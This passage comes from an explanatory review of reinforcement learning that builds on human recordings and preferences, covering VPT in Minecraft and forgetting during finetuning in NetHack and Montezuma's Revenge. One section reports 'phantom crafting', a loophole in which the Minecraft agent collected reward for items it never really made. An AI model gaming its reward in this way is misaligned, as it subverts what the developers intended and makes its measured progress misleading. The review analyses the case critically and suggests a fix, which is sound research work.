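In both cases, the recordings already existed, so the comparisons only had to show which recorded behaviour was wanted. Comparisons helped much less where the recordings were sparse. In one task from the second paper, where a moving point has to reach a corner of a square, the agent scored 927 for the top left corner and 6 for the bottom right with the same 2,000 comparisons. The paper attributes the weak results mainly to recordings that rarely visited some regions and to the limited information in the comparisons. The ten-comparison method had similar difficulty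 with long routes, scoring about 88 in a small maze but 28 and 22 in two versions of a large one.

Agents that must collect their own experience are closer to the Atari case. *UBP2* (2026) starts with no recordings, no pretrained reward model and no pretrained model of how the environment behaves. The paper still describes efficient use of human feedback as a challenge, and notes that several earlier methods save labels by using data or models prepared in advance. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) chooses comparisons in batches, using statistical methods for designing informative experiments. It reports that "a small number of preference queries" gave results competitive with training on the true reward.

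*SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs of clips whose movements differ clearly enough for a person to compare them easily. It also gives the agent an extra incentive to explore the kinds of situations that people have preferred.

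## Minecraft: finetuning with a hand-written reward for each step to a diamond pickaxe

The Atari agents imitated a few episodes of the same game they later played. In 2022, Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, pretrained their Minecraft agent, VPT, on much broader data, about 70,000 hours of online video. They then finetuned it with behavioral cloning on narrower recordings and with reinforcement learning. As far as they know, VPT was the first agent reported to craft a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes.

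Like a human player, the agent saw only the screen, though shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and used a mouse and keyboard. To craft anything, it had to open a menu and drag items into place or use a recipe book. Earlier agents with simplified controls had obtained diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute games.

### Working out which keys a player pressed

Behavioural cloning requires a record of the player's actions, but online gameplay videos don't show which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore built an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action taken at each frame from a stretch of video. To get training data, they paid contractors $20 an hour to play Minecraft while a program recorded the screen and their inputs. They trained the final model on 1,962 hours of these recordings.

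For a clip of T frames, the inverse dynamics model estimates

$$p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T),$$

while a policy has to estimate

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t).$$

The inverse dynamics model takes the whole clip as input, including frames after the action, while the policy receives only frames up to t because future frames aren't available during play.

If half of all players standing in front of a tree chop it and half walk past, no policy can predict the next action correctly more than half the time, however much data it has. A few frames later, the screen shows which action the player took, because either cracks have appeared in the trunk or the tree has moved out of view. A network that infers the action from these later frames only has to learn how the game responds to keys and mouse movements, which is the same for every player, while a network that predicts the action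 in advance also has to learn what people are trying to do.

Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model was about a hundred times more data-efficient than a policy cloned from the same recordings. On held-out contractor play, it predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements. It processed clips of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. Frames near the end of a clip have few later frames to help label them, so the researchers split each video into overlapping clips and kept only the labels for the middle 64 frames of each.

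An earlier method trained the inverse dynamics model on the cloned policy's own play. The quality of its labels therefore depended on how well the policy explored, because the model had no training data from situations the policy couldn't reach. Contractors reach most of the relevant situations by playing normally, so Baker and colleagues could train the inverse dynamics model just once, on their play.

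They also tested how much labelled play the method needed by training several inverse dynamics models on different amounts of contractor data. They used each model to label the same set of videos, then cloned a policy from each set of labels. The policies crafted nothing unless the labelling model had at least 10 hours of data, and made crafting tables only with 50 hours or more. Beyond 100 hours there was little or no improvement. The researchers estimate that $2,000 of contractor play could have produced most of their results, though they spent roughly $40,000 on data for the inverse dynamics model.

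But that test measured only simple crafting from the start of the game. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, warns that errors in inferred actions accumulate in unusual situations, where reliable labels matter most. Operating a furnace or mining a diamond is much rarer in beginners' videos than chopping wood, so the average accuracy may overstate how accurate the labels were for the later steps. The survey also wrongly credits VPT with learning to mine diamonds "from passive observation alone". The agent obtained diamonds only after reinforcement learning.

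Later projects extended the labelling method beyond Minecraft. *D2E* (2025) trained one inverse dynamics model on recordings from many kinds of desktop software and games, and reports that the model can infer actions in games it wasn't trained on. *Pixels to Play* (2025) used inferred labels to enlarge the training data for one model that plays several 3D games.

### What the pretrained agent could do

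Searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" produced about 270,000 hours of video. Much of it was unsuitable because it showed other game modes or had the player's face or a channel logo over the picture. Baker and colleagues paid workers to sort 8,800 screenshots, trained a classifier on the results and used it to cut the collection to 70,000 hours. They then trained a policy with half a billion weights by behavioral cloning on the labelled video, which took about nine days on 720 GPUs.

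Cloning can go wrong even with good data. People press nothing in about 35% of frames, because they are waiting or thinking. Early policies cloned from such recordings often pressed nothing over 95% of the time. The researchers fixed this by removing idle frames from the training data.

In 2,500 hour-long test games, the pretrained agent chopped trees, turned the logs into planks and sometimes made the planks into a crafting table, the block that players need to make most tools. It also swam, hunted animals, ate berries and fought zombies at night. It could climb by jumping and quickly placing a block under itself, a trick common among human players.

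The agent made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the contractors made 5.44. A proficient player takes about 50 seconds, or 970 actions, to make one. The agent got no further along the sequence of tools, but reinforcement learning from a random start could not get even that far. In tests with different amounts of data, agents began to make crafting tables only when pretraining used more than 5,000 hours of video.

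The pretrained agent could not take a goal as input, so it continued the game as a typical player might. Baker and colleagues tried to change this by training a version on the captions that accompanied some of the videos. Given the sentence "I'm going to chop wood", this agent collected more wood, and similar sentences led it to collect more seeds or dirt. A sentence about making a house had no clear effect. When told to make a wooden pickaxe while it had materials for a stone one, the agent often made the stone one, as most players would. The researchers considered this control too weak to be useful, so a new goal still required finetuning.

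### Cloning narrower recordings

Baker and colleagues first finetuned the agent with more behavioural cloning on two sets of recordings from the beginning of the game. The early-game set contained the first five minutes of online videos whose descriptions suggested a new world, about 3,000 hours in total. The house set contained about 420 hours of contractors building a basic house from dirt, wood and sand.

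Finetuning on the early-game recordings made the agent better at what it could already do. It collected 4.3 times as many logs, and made 6.1 times as many planks and 2.5 times as many crafting tables. All of these videos had been in the pretraining data, so the extra training only shifted the agent's behavior towards that of somebody starting a game.

The house recordings had a larger effect. The agent made 213 times as many crafting tables and 59 times as many planks, and it began to make tools. To make a wooden pickaxe, it had to place a crafting table, open it and use the larger crafting grid inside. It then mined cobblestone with the pickaxe and made stone tools, which take a proficient player about 2.3 minutes, or 2,790 actions.

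Many contractors made these tools in the first two minutes, before they started on the house. But an agent trained from scratch on their recordings did far worse than one that had first trained on the online videos, and agents made stone tools only when the pretraining used the full 70,000 hours. Pretraining seems to have given the agent the skills to carry out the sequence it learned from the contractors.

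Besides differing in content from the other set, the house recordings had the true actions rather than inferred ones and came from the version of the game that the researchers used for testing. Baker and colleagues suspect that their larger networks had adapted too closely to the look of online video and that contractor recordings quickly corrected this. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of what was on the screen.

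The counts are also weak evidence that the agent made items for a purpose. If the 213-fold increase applies to the original rate of 0.19 an hour, the agent was making about 40 crafting tables an hour, while a player building a house needs one or two. The researchers measured items made and collected, but did not report how often the agent finished a house.

Zero-shot performance was a poor predictor of performance after finetuning. The pretrained agent stopped improving about a third of the way through pretraining, but finetuning later versions of it kept producing better agents. The smallest of three networks, with 71 million weights, played best before finetuning and made some wooden tools, but the largest played best after finetuning on the house recordings.

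### Points for each item

The goal of reinforcement learning was to obtain a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. Baker and colleagues chose which items to reward by working backwards from the pickaxe. It requires three diamonds and two sticks, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and so on back to the first log. They also rewarded coal and torches because people find them useful, and they rewarded collecting eight logs although five are enough.

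The table gives the reward for each kind of item once the agent has gathered the full quantity.

| Items, with the quantity in brackets if more than one | Reward for each kind |
|---|---|
| Logs (8), planks (20), sticks (16), crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone (11), stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 |
| Coal (5), torches (16) | 2 |
| Iron ore (3), iron ingots (3), iron pickaxe | 4 |
| Diamonds (3), diamond pickaxe | 8 |

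Splitting the reward for each type of item across its quantity keeps the agent from valuing bulk items too highly. One plank earns 1/20 of a point, while a crafting table earns a whole point. Without this split, the agent might keep making planks instead of using them for a table. A complete set of items is worth 40 points, but the agent could earn more because it is rewarded for every diamond and diamond pickaxe, with no limit on the number.

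The researchers wrote this reward by hand, using their knowledge of which items lead to a diamond pickaxe. They did not use human preferences or train a network to predict the reward. People also contributed the recordings that the agent imitated.

The list made rewards much less sparse. A proficient player usually needs more than 24,000 actions to make a diamond pickaxe, but an episode lasted only 12,000. If the reward had covered only the finished pickaxe, an agent would have had to play faster than most people to earn anything. With the list, it could earn a fraction of a point from a single log, although long gaps remained between the later items.

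Rewards for intermediate steps can also be what Baker and colleagues call deceptive, meaning that the best way to get one item makes the next one harder to get. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to earn the reward for cobblestone is to dig straight down. This leaves the crafting table on the surface, where the agent can't use it to make a stone pickaxe. A better player picks up the table first, which takes a few seconds and earns no immediate reward.

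### Four starting points compared

The researchers compared four runs. To save compute, they used a network with about 248 million weights, half the size of their largest. The general model was trained on all the online video, and the early-game model was trained further on the early-game set by behavioral cloning.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|
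| Random | No | Sticks occasionally, but never logs reliably |
| General model | Yes | Items up to iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | Yes | Every item, including some diamond pickaxes |
| Early-game model | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

Training lasted about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or nearly 25 years of play. It took six days on 80 GPUs and more than 56,000 CPUs.

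The randomly initialized agent earned almost no reward. It got its few sticks by breaking leaves, a slow method that doesn't require logs. Rewarding every step was therefore not enough by itself. Baker and colleagues did not test a pretrained agent rewarded only for the diamond pickaxe, so their results can't show how much of the success came from rewarding the earlier steps. But the pretrained agent could not make even a wooden pickaxe before finetuning, which suggests it would have learned nothing from a reward for the diamond pickaxe alone.

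The general model earned about 13 points an episode and the early-game model about 25, even though the general model had already been trained on the early-game videos, which made up only about 4% of the pretraining data. Extra behavioral cloning on the opening minutes made the agent more likely to complete the first steps, which gave it many more chances to practise the later ones.

The choice between the two finetuning sets was less obvious. In preliminary runs, an agent that started from the model finetuned on house recordings learned faster at first, as one would expect since it already made stone tools. But after about 800,000 episodes, the early-game model overtook it and showed signs of learning to smelt iron, so the researchers used the early-game model for their main experiment. They don't explain the reversal. The house contractors may have had no reason to smelt anything, because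 their instructions limited them to simple materials and wooden or stone tools. Cloning their play may then have made the agent less likely to use a furnace.

Without the KL penalty, the early-game model stopped making progress after about 100,000 episodes. It learned to obtain only the four items it could already make before reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues think that it lost the skills needed for the next steps while it was practising the first ones. Later experiments in NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge examined this kind of forgetting directly. In the runs with the penalty, the penalty's weight fell from 0.2 to about 0.03 over about 4,000 rounds of training, so by the end the agent could depart much more freely from human habits.

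The comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect, because the run without the penalty also used a learning rate almost seven times lower, so each update changed the network less. The researchers chose this rate as the best of five they tried. At the standard rate, the agent did not even learn to collect logs. They suspect that the penalty also prevents harmful large changes early in training, before the agent has learned to estimate future rewards. The run without it may therefore have failed partly because training was unstable or slow, not only because the agent forgot. Each result comes from a single run because the experiments were too expensive to repeat.

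### The agent and human players

By the end of training, the best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, compared with 57% for human players with the same goal. It obtained diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, compared with 15% for people, but made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%, compared with 12% for people.

Baker and colleagues describe the agent as human-level at making iron pickaxes and mining diamonds. This is fair for a ten-minute game, but the conditions favoured the agent. It had trained for the equivalent of decades in ten-minute episodes. The contractors had 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, so they had less reason to hurry, and the human figures appear to count only what they obtained in the first ten.

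The agent was clearly weak at the final step. People who found a diamond went on to make the pickaxe about four times in five, while the agent did so about one time in eight. Making the pickaxe takes three diamonds, two sticks and a crafting table. The agent reached this stage in fewer than a fifth of its episodes, presumably often with little time left, so it had much less practice at this step than at any earlier one.

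The agent also learned to explore caves, dig in efficient patterns and return to crafting tables it had placed earlier, none of which the reward specified. The reward list reflected what people would find useful, but the agent didn't need everything on it. The researchers had included coal because they expected the agent to use it as furnace fuel. It rarely did, and sometimes burned its old wooden pickaxes instead once it was ready to make iron tools. It also rarely placed torches or collected the spare logs.

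OpenAI released the trained networks, so other researchers could study how they make decisions, as *Interpretability in Action* (2024) did. A later agent called Dreamer obtained diamonds without human recordings by learning a model of the game.

### Why the general model stopped at smelting

The general model learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces but never to turn the ore into ingots. To do that, a player has to place the furnace, open it, put ore and fuel into separate slots, wait and take out the result. None of these steps earns a reward until the first ingot appears.

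Baker and colleagues think that the general model was too unlikely to smelt an ingot by itself, even when it had everything it needed. If it did so once in a million episodes, a run of 1.3 million episodes would include about one success, which is far too few to learn from. At a rate of once in 10,000 episodes, the run would include about 130 successes, and each would make the next more likely. Such a difference in the starting policy can therefore determine whether an agent gets past a step or stays stuck there for the whole run.

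Four years later, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave a different explanation in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their developers. They describe a loophole in VPT's reward. Minecraft has a recipe book that players can click to lay out the ingredients for an item. If a player clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the ingredients appear in the crafting grid, the item can show up in the inventory even though the player never made it. The player uses up no materials and can't use the item. The game doesn't record the item as crafted, but VPT's reward function counted it as obtained and awarded the points.

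Dharna and colleagues call this phantom crafting, or ghost-crafting. An agent that uses it for a crafting table gets 1 point but has no table to put on the ground, so it can't make a real wooden pickaxe. Without the pickaxe, it can't mine cobblestone or anything that comes later. Without a working table, the agent can earn only 4 of the 40 points for a complete set (for logs, planks, sticks and the table itself), unless it fakes other items as well.

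This reward hacking happened with a hand-written reward and no reward model. When human players have an item in their inventory, somebody almost always made it or found it, so checking the inventory looks safe. The KL penalty was active in this run too, but probably offered little protection. Opening the recipe book, clicking an item and closing the inventory are all normal actions, and only their timing is unusual, so the penalty for the sequence may have been small.

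According to Dharna and colleagues, the early-game model did not fall into this trap. The VPT researchers attribute this to its stronger habit of crafting items properly, which often led it to the larger rewards that follow. Once an agent regularly earns those rewards, making a phantom table loses far more reward than the single point it brings, so the agent has no incentive to use the loophole even though it remains open.

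The story is broadly credible. Jeff Clune worked on both papers, and Dharna and colleagues list the account as new. But VPT's appendix doesn't mention phantom crafting. Its example of a deceptive reward is the crafting table left on the surface, which is an ordinary planning problem rather than a fault in the game. Dharna and colleagues give no figures for how often the agent used the loophole, and they present its role in the failure as the researchers' hypothesis.

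Dharna and colleagues (2026) also contradict the original results when they say that the general model failed to learn even the prerequisites for making a pickaxe. Baker and colleagues report that the model learned to mine iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe. Iron ore has no crafting recipe, so the agent could not have obtained it through the recipe book and must have had real pickaxes in the episodes where it mined ore. Dharna and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning on tasks such as building a house and running a farm, but the VPT paper reports it only for the diamond pickaxe.

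Both explanations could still be partly right. Furnaces are crafted items, so the reward function could have counted phantom furnaces as real ones. An agent with real pickaxes and phantom furnaces would mine ore, collect the point for a furnace and then have nothing to smelt in, which matches where the general model stopped. Neither paper tests this. The game's crafting records could show whether it happened, because phantom items don't appear in them. Using those records instead of the inventory to reward crafted items would also have prevented the agent from earning points for phantom ones.

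## NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge: how finetuning erases skills

Without its KL penalty, VPT's early-game model soon stopped making progress, and Baker and colleagues suspected that it had forgotten skills it would need later. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues studied this kind of forgetting directly in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024). They finetuned pretrained agents in NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a simulated robot task, and tested throughout training whether the agents kept their original skills. In all three, plain finetuning destroyed skills before the agent had a chance to use them.

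### States near the start and states further on

Wołczyk and colleagues divide a task's states into two sets. CLOSE contains the states an agent easily reaches from the start, and FAR contains the states it can reach only through CLOSE. In a game with levels, a beginner sees the first level in every episode and almost never sees the later ones.

One of their examples is a robot arm that has to open a drawer and then pick up an object and move it. Its policy can already pick up and place objects, but it has never opened a drawer. Every attempt begins at the closed drawer, so at first all the training data come from there. The policy rapidly lost its ability to handle objects before it learned to open the drawer, and then it struggled to relearn how to handle them.

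Finetuning can damage the agent's ability to pick up objects, even though nothing in the reward discouraged it, because the network uses the same weights in every state. An update that makes a better action more likely at the drawer also changes the action probabilities elsewhere, and without data from the later stage, no other update corrects these side effects.

A toy problem in the same paper is small enough to work through by hand. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then walks left to go home. It observes −c on the way out and c on the way back, where c is a fixed number, and its policy is

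$$\pi(\text{right}\mid o)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(wo+b)}}.$$

The weight w lets the agent behave differently on the two walks, while the bias b pushes it in the same direction on both. Suppose w and b start at zero, and pretraining only on the walk home raises the probability of moving left there to 95%. Finetuning then starts the agent at home, with the apple 30 steps away and a limit of 100 steps.

If c is 0.1, nearly all of the learning goes into the bias. To reach the apple in time, the agent has to move right on about 65% of its steps on the way out. By the time it has learned to do this, the probability of moving left on the way home has fallen from 95% to 38%. If c is 1, the changes to w and b cancel out on the way home, and the probability stays at 95%. In their experiments, Wołczyk and colleagues likewise found more forgetting when c was small. Forgetting also got worse as they moved the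 apple further away, because the agent took longer to reach it for the first time.

### Two causes of forgetting

The paper distinguishes two situations that lead to this problem. In the first, a state coverage gap, pretraining covered only the later part of the task, as with the drawer and the apple. The agent plays well in FAR but does not know what to do in CLOSE.

In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent starts as a slightly faulty copy of an expert that can play the whole task. Small faults add up over a long game. If a copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it survives 1,000 steps 37% of the time but 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time. It therefore seldom reaches the later states, even though the expert's recordings included them, so most of the finetuning data again come from the beginning of the game.

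In both cases, the agent can forget skills it needs later in the task. However, the pretrained policy performs well at the beginning of the task only with imperfect cloning, and this affects which remedy works.

### Three penalties against forgetting

Researchers in continual learning, which studies how networks learn a series of tasks, had already developed ways to retain old knowledge. Wołczyk and colleagues added these methods to finetuning as extra loss terms.

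Elastic weight consolidation protects the weights of the network. Its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{EWC}}=\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\mathrm{ref}})^2,$$

where θ^ref are the pretrained weights. The factor F_i comes from the Fisher information matrix and estimates how strongly the policy's action probabilities depend on weight i. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 1 to the loss if F_i is 100, but only 0.01 if F_i is 1. This steers new learning towards weights that mattered little to the old behaviour.

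Replayed cloning and kickstarting protect the agent's behaviour instead:

$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad L_{\mathrm{KS}}=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big].$$

Replayed cloning and kickstarting use the same KL divergence between the pretrained and current policies, but they average it over different observations. Replayed cloning uses a stored set 𝓑 from the earlier training data, so the agent keeps training on later parts of the game even while it is stuck at the beginning. Kickstarting uses observations from the agent's current play, as VPT's penalty did. It needs no stored recordings, but it can't preserve behaviour in places the agent no longer reaches.

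### NetHack: a faulty copy of an expert

NetHack is a dungeon game from the 1980s that draws its maps in text characters. The player has to retrieve an amulet from a dungeon with more than 50 levels and return to the surface. Death is permanent, and each game generates a new dungeon, so an agent can't memorise a route.

The pretrained policy came from Tuyls and colleagues, who trained it in 2023 by behavioural cloning on 115 billion transitions from games played by AutoAscend. AutoAscend follows hand-written rules and was the strongest NetHack bot at the time. Playing a human monk, the cloned policy averaged 5,218 points, the best result for a neural network until then. However, it rarely left the first level, while AutoAscend often went deeper.

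Wołczyk and colleagues then finetuned this policy with reinforcement learning, using the increase in the game's own score as the reward. Motif, a NetHack agent that Dharna and colleagues describe, instead used a reward model fitted to a language model's judgements. The table gives averages over 1,000 games for each run at the end of training.

| Training method | Score | Dungeon level | Game turns |
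|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 776 | 1.06 | 6,696 |
| Plain finetuning | 647 | 1.02 | 7,756 |
| Finetuning with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 1.41 | 16,725 |
| Finetuning with replayed cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 | 22,895 |
| Finetuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 | 24,436 |

With plain finetuning, the agent lost 88% of its original score and ended below an agent with no pretraining. Elastic weight consolidation reduced the loss, but the agent still finished worse than it had started. Kickstarting doubled the score, though results varied widely between games. Some reached 50,000 points and many ended at around 1,000, partly because the first level sometimes contains monsters that are hard to beat.

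The pretrained weights seem to have mattered as well as the penalty. In earlier work, Hambro and colleagues started from random weights and scored 2,090 points with kickstarting and 2,809 with replayed cloning, though other details of their training also differed.

To test the later skills separately, Wołczyk and colleagues had AutoAscend play 200 games up to level 4, saved each one and let the finetuned agents continue from there. They did the same for Sokoban, a side branch of the dungeon where the player pushes boulders into pits. Kickstarting and replayed cloning consistently improved play on level 4, while elastic weight consolidation helped only for a time.

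In Sokoban, replayed cloning preserved the skill better than kickstarting. Solving the puzzle unlocks equipment that is valuable later but brings no immediate points, so plain finetuning moves the agent towards other behaviour. Kickstarting gave little protection because the agent didn't reach Sokoban early in finetuning, while replayed cloning kept training the agent on AutoAscend's solutions. But the retained skill hardly affected the final scores, because the agents almost never filled a pit in games that started from the beginning.

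Plain finetuning kept the usual bonus for randomness in the agent's actions while the runs with retention left it out, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retention. The bonus may have contributed to the collapse in NetHack, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the robot experiments used the same learning algorithm in every condition and showed similar forgetting.

### Montezuma's Revenge: pretraining on the later rooms

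In Montezuma's Revenge, Wołczyk and colleagues deliberately created a state coverage gap by pretraining an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then finetuning it on the whole game from Room 1. The agent's reward was the game's score plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens.

They tested the agent in Room 7 at intervals. It succeeded if it got a coin or an item, or left by a different passage from the one it entered through. With plain finetuning, the success rate dropped considerably. It began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started to reach Room 7 in ordinary play, but never returned to its original level. With replayed cloning or elastic weight consolidation, the success rate stayed close to its original level throughout.

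Replayed cloning also produced the best overall score, pulling ahead of plain finetuning at about the same point, 20 million steps. The agent with elastic weight consolidation learned faster than the one with plain finetuning but levelled off at a lower score. Preserving every important weight may have protected the agent's performance in Room 7 but limited its learning in the rest of the game.

Kickstarting, the best method in NetHack, failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge. The pretrained policy had never encountered Rooms 1 to 6, so its action probabilities there were a poor guide, but kickstarting kept pushing the agent to match them. The NetHack policy, by contrast, had trained on many examples of the first level. Replayed cloning avoided the problem in Montezuma's Revenge because its stored observations came only from the later rooms, which left the agent free to change its behaviour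 in the early ones.

Some of what the agents learned in pretraining still helped in unfamiliar rooms. The finetuned agents, even those without retention, left Room 1 quickly, while the agent trained from scratch spent a long time in the first two rooms. Later in training, the agent with replayed cloning visited more rooms than the plainly finetuned one, which suggests that finetuning can also erase a general ability to explore.

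The imitation loss in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues also kept training the agents on old recordings, which may be why removing it hurt their performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

### What the robot experiments isolate

The robot task is less like a game, but it needed little enough compute for Wołczyk and colleagues to run it at least 20 times per condition. An arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object into place, unplug a peg and push an object around a wall, in that order. The pretrained policy could do the last two steps every time but neither of the first two.

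Plain finetuning was almost indistinguishable from training from scratch. With replayed cloning, the arm completed all four tasks in 80% of episodes, equivalent to about 95% success on each task if the tasks were independent.

Changing the order of the tasks tested the explanation most clearly. When the familiar tasks came first, plain finetuning caused no forgetting and did as well as the retention methods, or slightly better. Pretrained skills are therefore at risk mainly when the agent needs them late in an episode, because it keeps getting data about skills it uses at the start of every episode.

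The researchers also varied how many new tasks came before the familiar ones. They measured the benefit of pretraining on a scale where 0 means no advantage over a random start and 1 means success throughout training. For pushing an object around a wall, plain finetuning lost most of the benefit with one new task first, scoring 0.18, and scored 0.00 with four. With replayed cloning, the scores were 0.93 and 0.97.

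An agent can also fail at a task without forgetting all of it. After 100,000 steps of plain finetuning, the policy still gave high probabilities to some of the correct actions for the wall task, but its success rate had fallen to zero. When it later relearned the task, it found a different solution, so it had not simply recovered the old skill.

Replayed cloning still preserved skills with only 100 stored samples, although performance on the familiar tasks dropped further at first. Making the network larger had no clear effect on forgetting. But the largest networks in that test had only four layers of 1,024 units, so the result is weak evidence about today's large pretrained models.

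### Whether reinforcement learning usually causes forgetting

Several newer papers report that reinforcement learning causes relatively little forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared it with supervised finetuning on language models and simulated robot tasks. Both methods improved performance on the new task, but supervised finetuning reduced performance on other tasks much more. Reinforcement learning also changed the policy less, as measured by KL divergence, and the size of this change predicted how much the model forgot.

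In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same difference between the two methods in language models tested on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. They attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself produces during training, rather than to KL regularisation.

These results are consistent with the NetHack experiments, because a method can forget less than supervised finetuning and still forget a lot. The training data also differ. A language model can train on any prompt in its training set, however badly it answers the others, but a game-playing agent sees level 4 only if it survives levels 1 to 3. An agent trained on-policy therefore can't practice a skill in situations that its current policy never reaches.

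Large pretrained models may also be more robust to forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) finetuned vision-language-action models, which take camera images and written instructions and output robot movements, on one task after another. Plain reinforcement learning caused little forgetting when it combined on-policy training, a large pretrained model, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Removing any one of these three brought the forgetting back.

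Wołczyk and colleagues did not test LoRA or models with more than a billion weights, and their NetHack policy had about 33 million. The collapse they saw may therefore be less severe in a large agent. But LoRA alone is not a dependable safeguard. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites evidence that language models finetuned with LoRA lose earlier abilities, sometimes about as much as with full finetuning. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes forgetting as a central failure mode, particularly when the reward covers only a small part of what the pretrained model can do.

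### Retention can preserve faults

A retention penalty discourages changes to bad habits as much as changes to skills. Suppose a cloned NetHack agent attacks a dangerous monster with probability 0.9 and retreats with probability 0.1, but would do better with those probabilities reversed. Reversing them produces a KL divergence of 1.76 at that observation, the same as reversing an equally strong good habit. The reward has to outweigh the penalty before the agent corrects its mistake, which is difficult if the benefit of retreating comes much later.

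Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that retention can be harmful if the pretrained policy is poor, because it keeps the agent from improving. Kickstarting in Montezuma's Revenge is an extreme case, and imitating a weak demonstrator in Enduro is a milder one.

One remedy is to reduce the penalty over time, as Baker and colleagues did. In NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues multiplied the weight of the kickstarting loss by 0.99998 after each update, so it halved about every 35,000 updates. The agent eventually scored twice as much as the policy that the penalty pulled it towards. But if the penalty fades too soon, it stops protecting skills before the agent reaches the part of the game where it needs them.

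Another option is replayed cloning, which lets developers choose which recordings to store. They could keep examples of Sokoban and leave out situations that the expert handles badly. But they would need to know in advance which old behaviour is worth keeping, and Wołczyk and colleagues note that this may be hard to identify. The Sokoban skill looked useless when judged by immediate reward, so an automatic rule based on early scores would probably have discarded it.

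Some pretrained components may not be worth preserving. Many reinforcement learning methods train a Q-function, which estimates the value of each action, alongside the policy. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared a pretrained Q-function with a randomly initialised one, using the same pretrained policy, in six simulated robot-arm tasks. Pretraining the Q-function brought little or no improvement and sometimes slowed learning.

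Their explanation is that a pretrained Q-function estimates how well an action works out if the *old* policy continues afterwards. Finetuning needs estimates for the improved policy, which may get better results after the same action. Even when the starting policy succeeded almost every time, the two Q-functions ranked some actions differently. Dong and colleagues collected new experience with several policies trained on the same kind of data, which gave the Q-function a wider range of actions to compare. This raised performance by 26% on average over ordinary Q-function pretraining.

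Wołczyk and colleagues likewise applied their penalties only to the policy and left the value estimates free to change. Before finetuning on NetHack, they trained the value estimates for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen, to make the start of finetuning more stable.

### Where NetHack results stand now

Recent NetHack research has largely turned to language models. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave models a library of 78 skills written in code, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. The model chooses a skill, and the code carries out the individual moves. Across 14 models without finetuning, choosing skills instead of single moves raised the average score from 84 to 318.

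They also finetuned two small models with reinforcement learning, with and without first training them to imitate 1,024 games played by a larger model. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5 scored 216 with the skill library before training, 626 after imitation alone, 675 after reinforcement learning alone and 1,016 after imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B improved by a similar proportion, and for both models, adding imitation raised the final score by about 51% over reinforcement learning alone.

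Reinforcement learning did not erase the imitated behaviour in this experiment. The runs lasted only 264 updates, and the code skills stayed fixed, so training could change when the model used a skill but not the skill itself.

These scores are far below the kickstarted agent's 10,588 points, but score is an imperfect measure of progress. The finetuned Qwen model reached dungeon level 5.9 on average and the kickstarted agent reached 2.7, although the two experiments used different setups. Expert players can also win NetHack with a low score.

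BALROG, a set of games for testing language models, uses a measure more closely tied to winning. According to *PRO-LONG* (2026), it takes the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level an agent reaches and gives the chance that a human game at that point ends in victory. In early results on BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page, the best model, o1-preview, scored 1.57%. The finetuned Qwen model scored 5.25% with the skill library. Cupiał and colleagues write that their results "do not come close to solving NetHack".

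An agent can also improve without changing its weights. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten NetHack games at a time, review them, and save notes and small programs for later games. Over 40 rounds, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 to 6,000. For example, after one character died while praying, the model added a rule to pray only through a program it had written, and in a later game the prayer healed its character. Claude Opus 5 improved from about 1,500 to 1,900, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420.

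Finetuning can't overwrite a skill if the weights stay frozen, but an agent's saved notes and programs can still make its play worse. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go until the last round, when a mistake in building one of its tools sharply reduced its performance.

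## Minecraft diamonds through a learned model of the game

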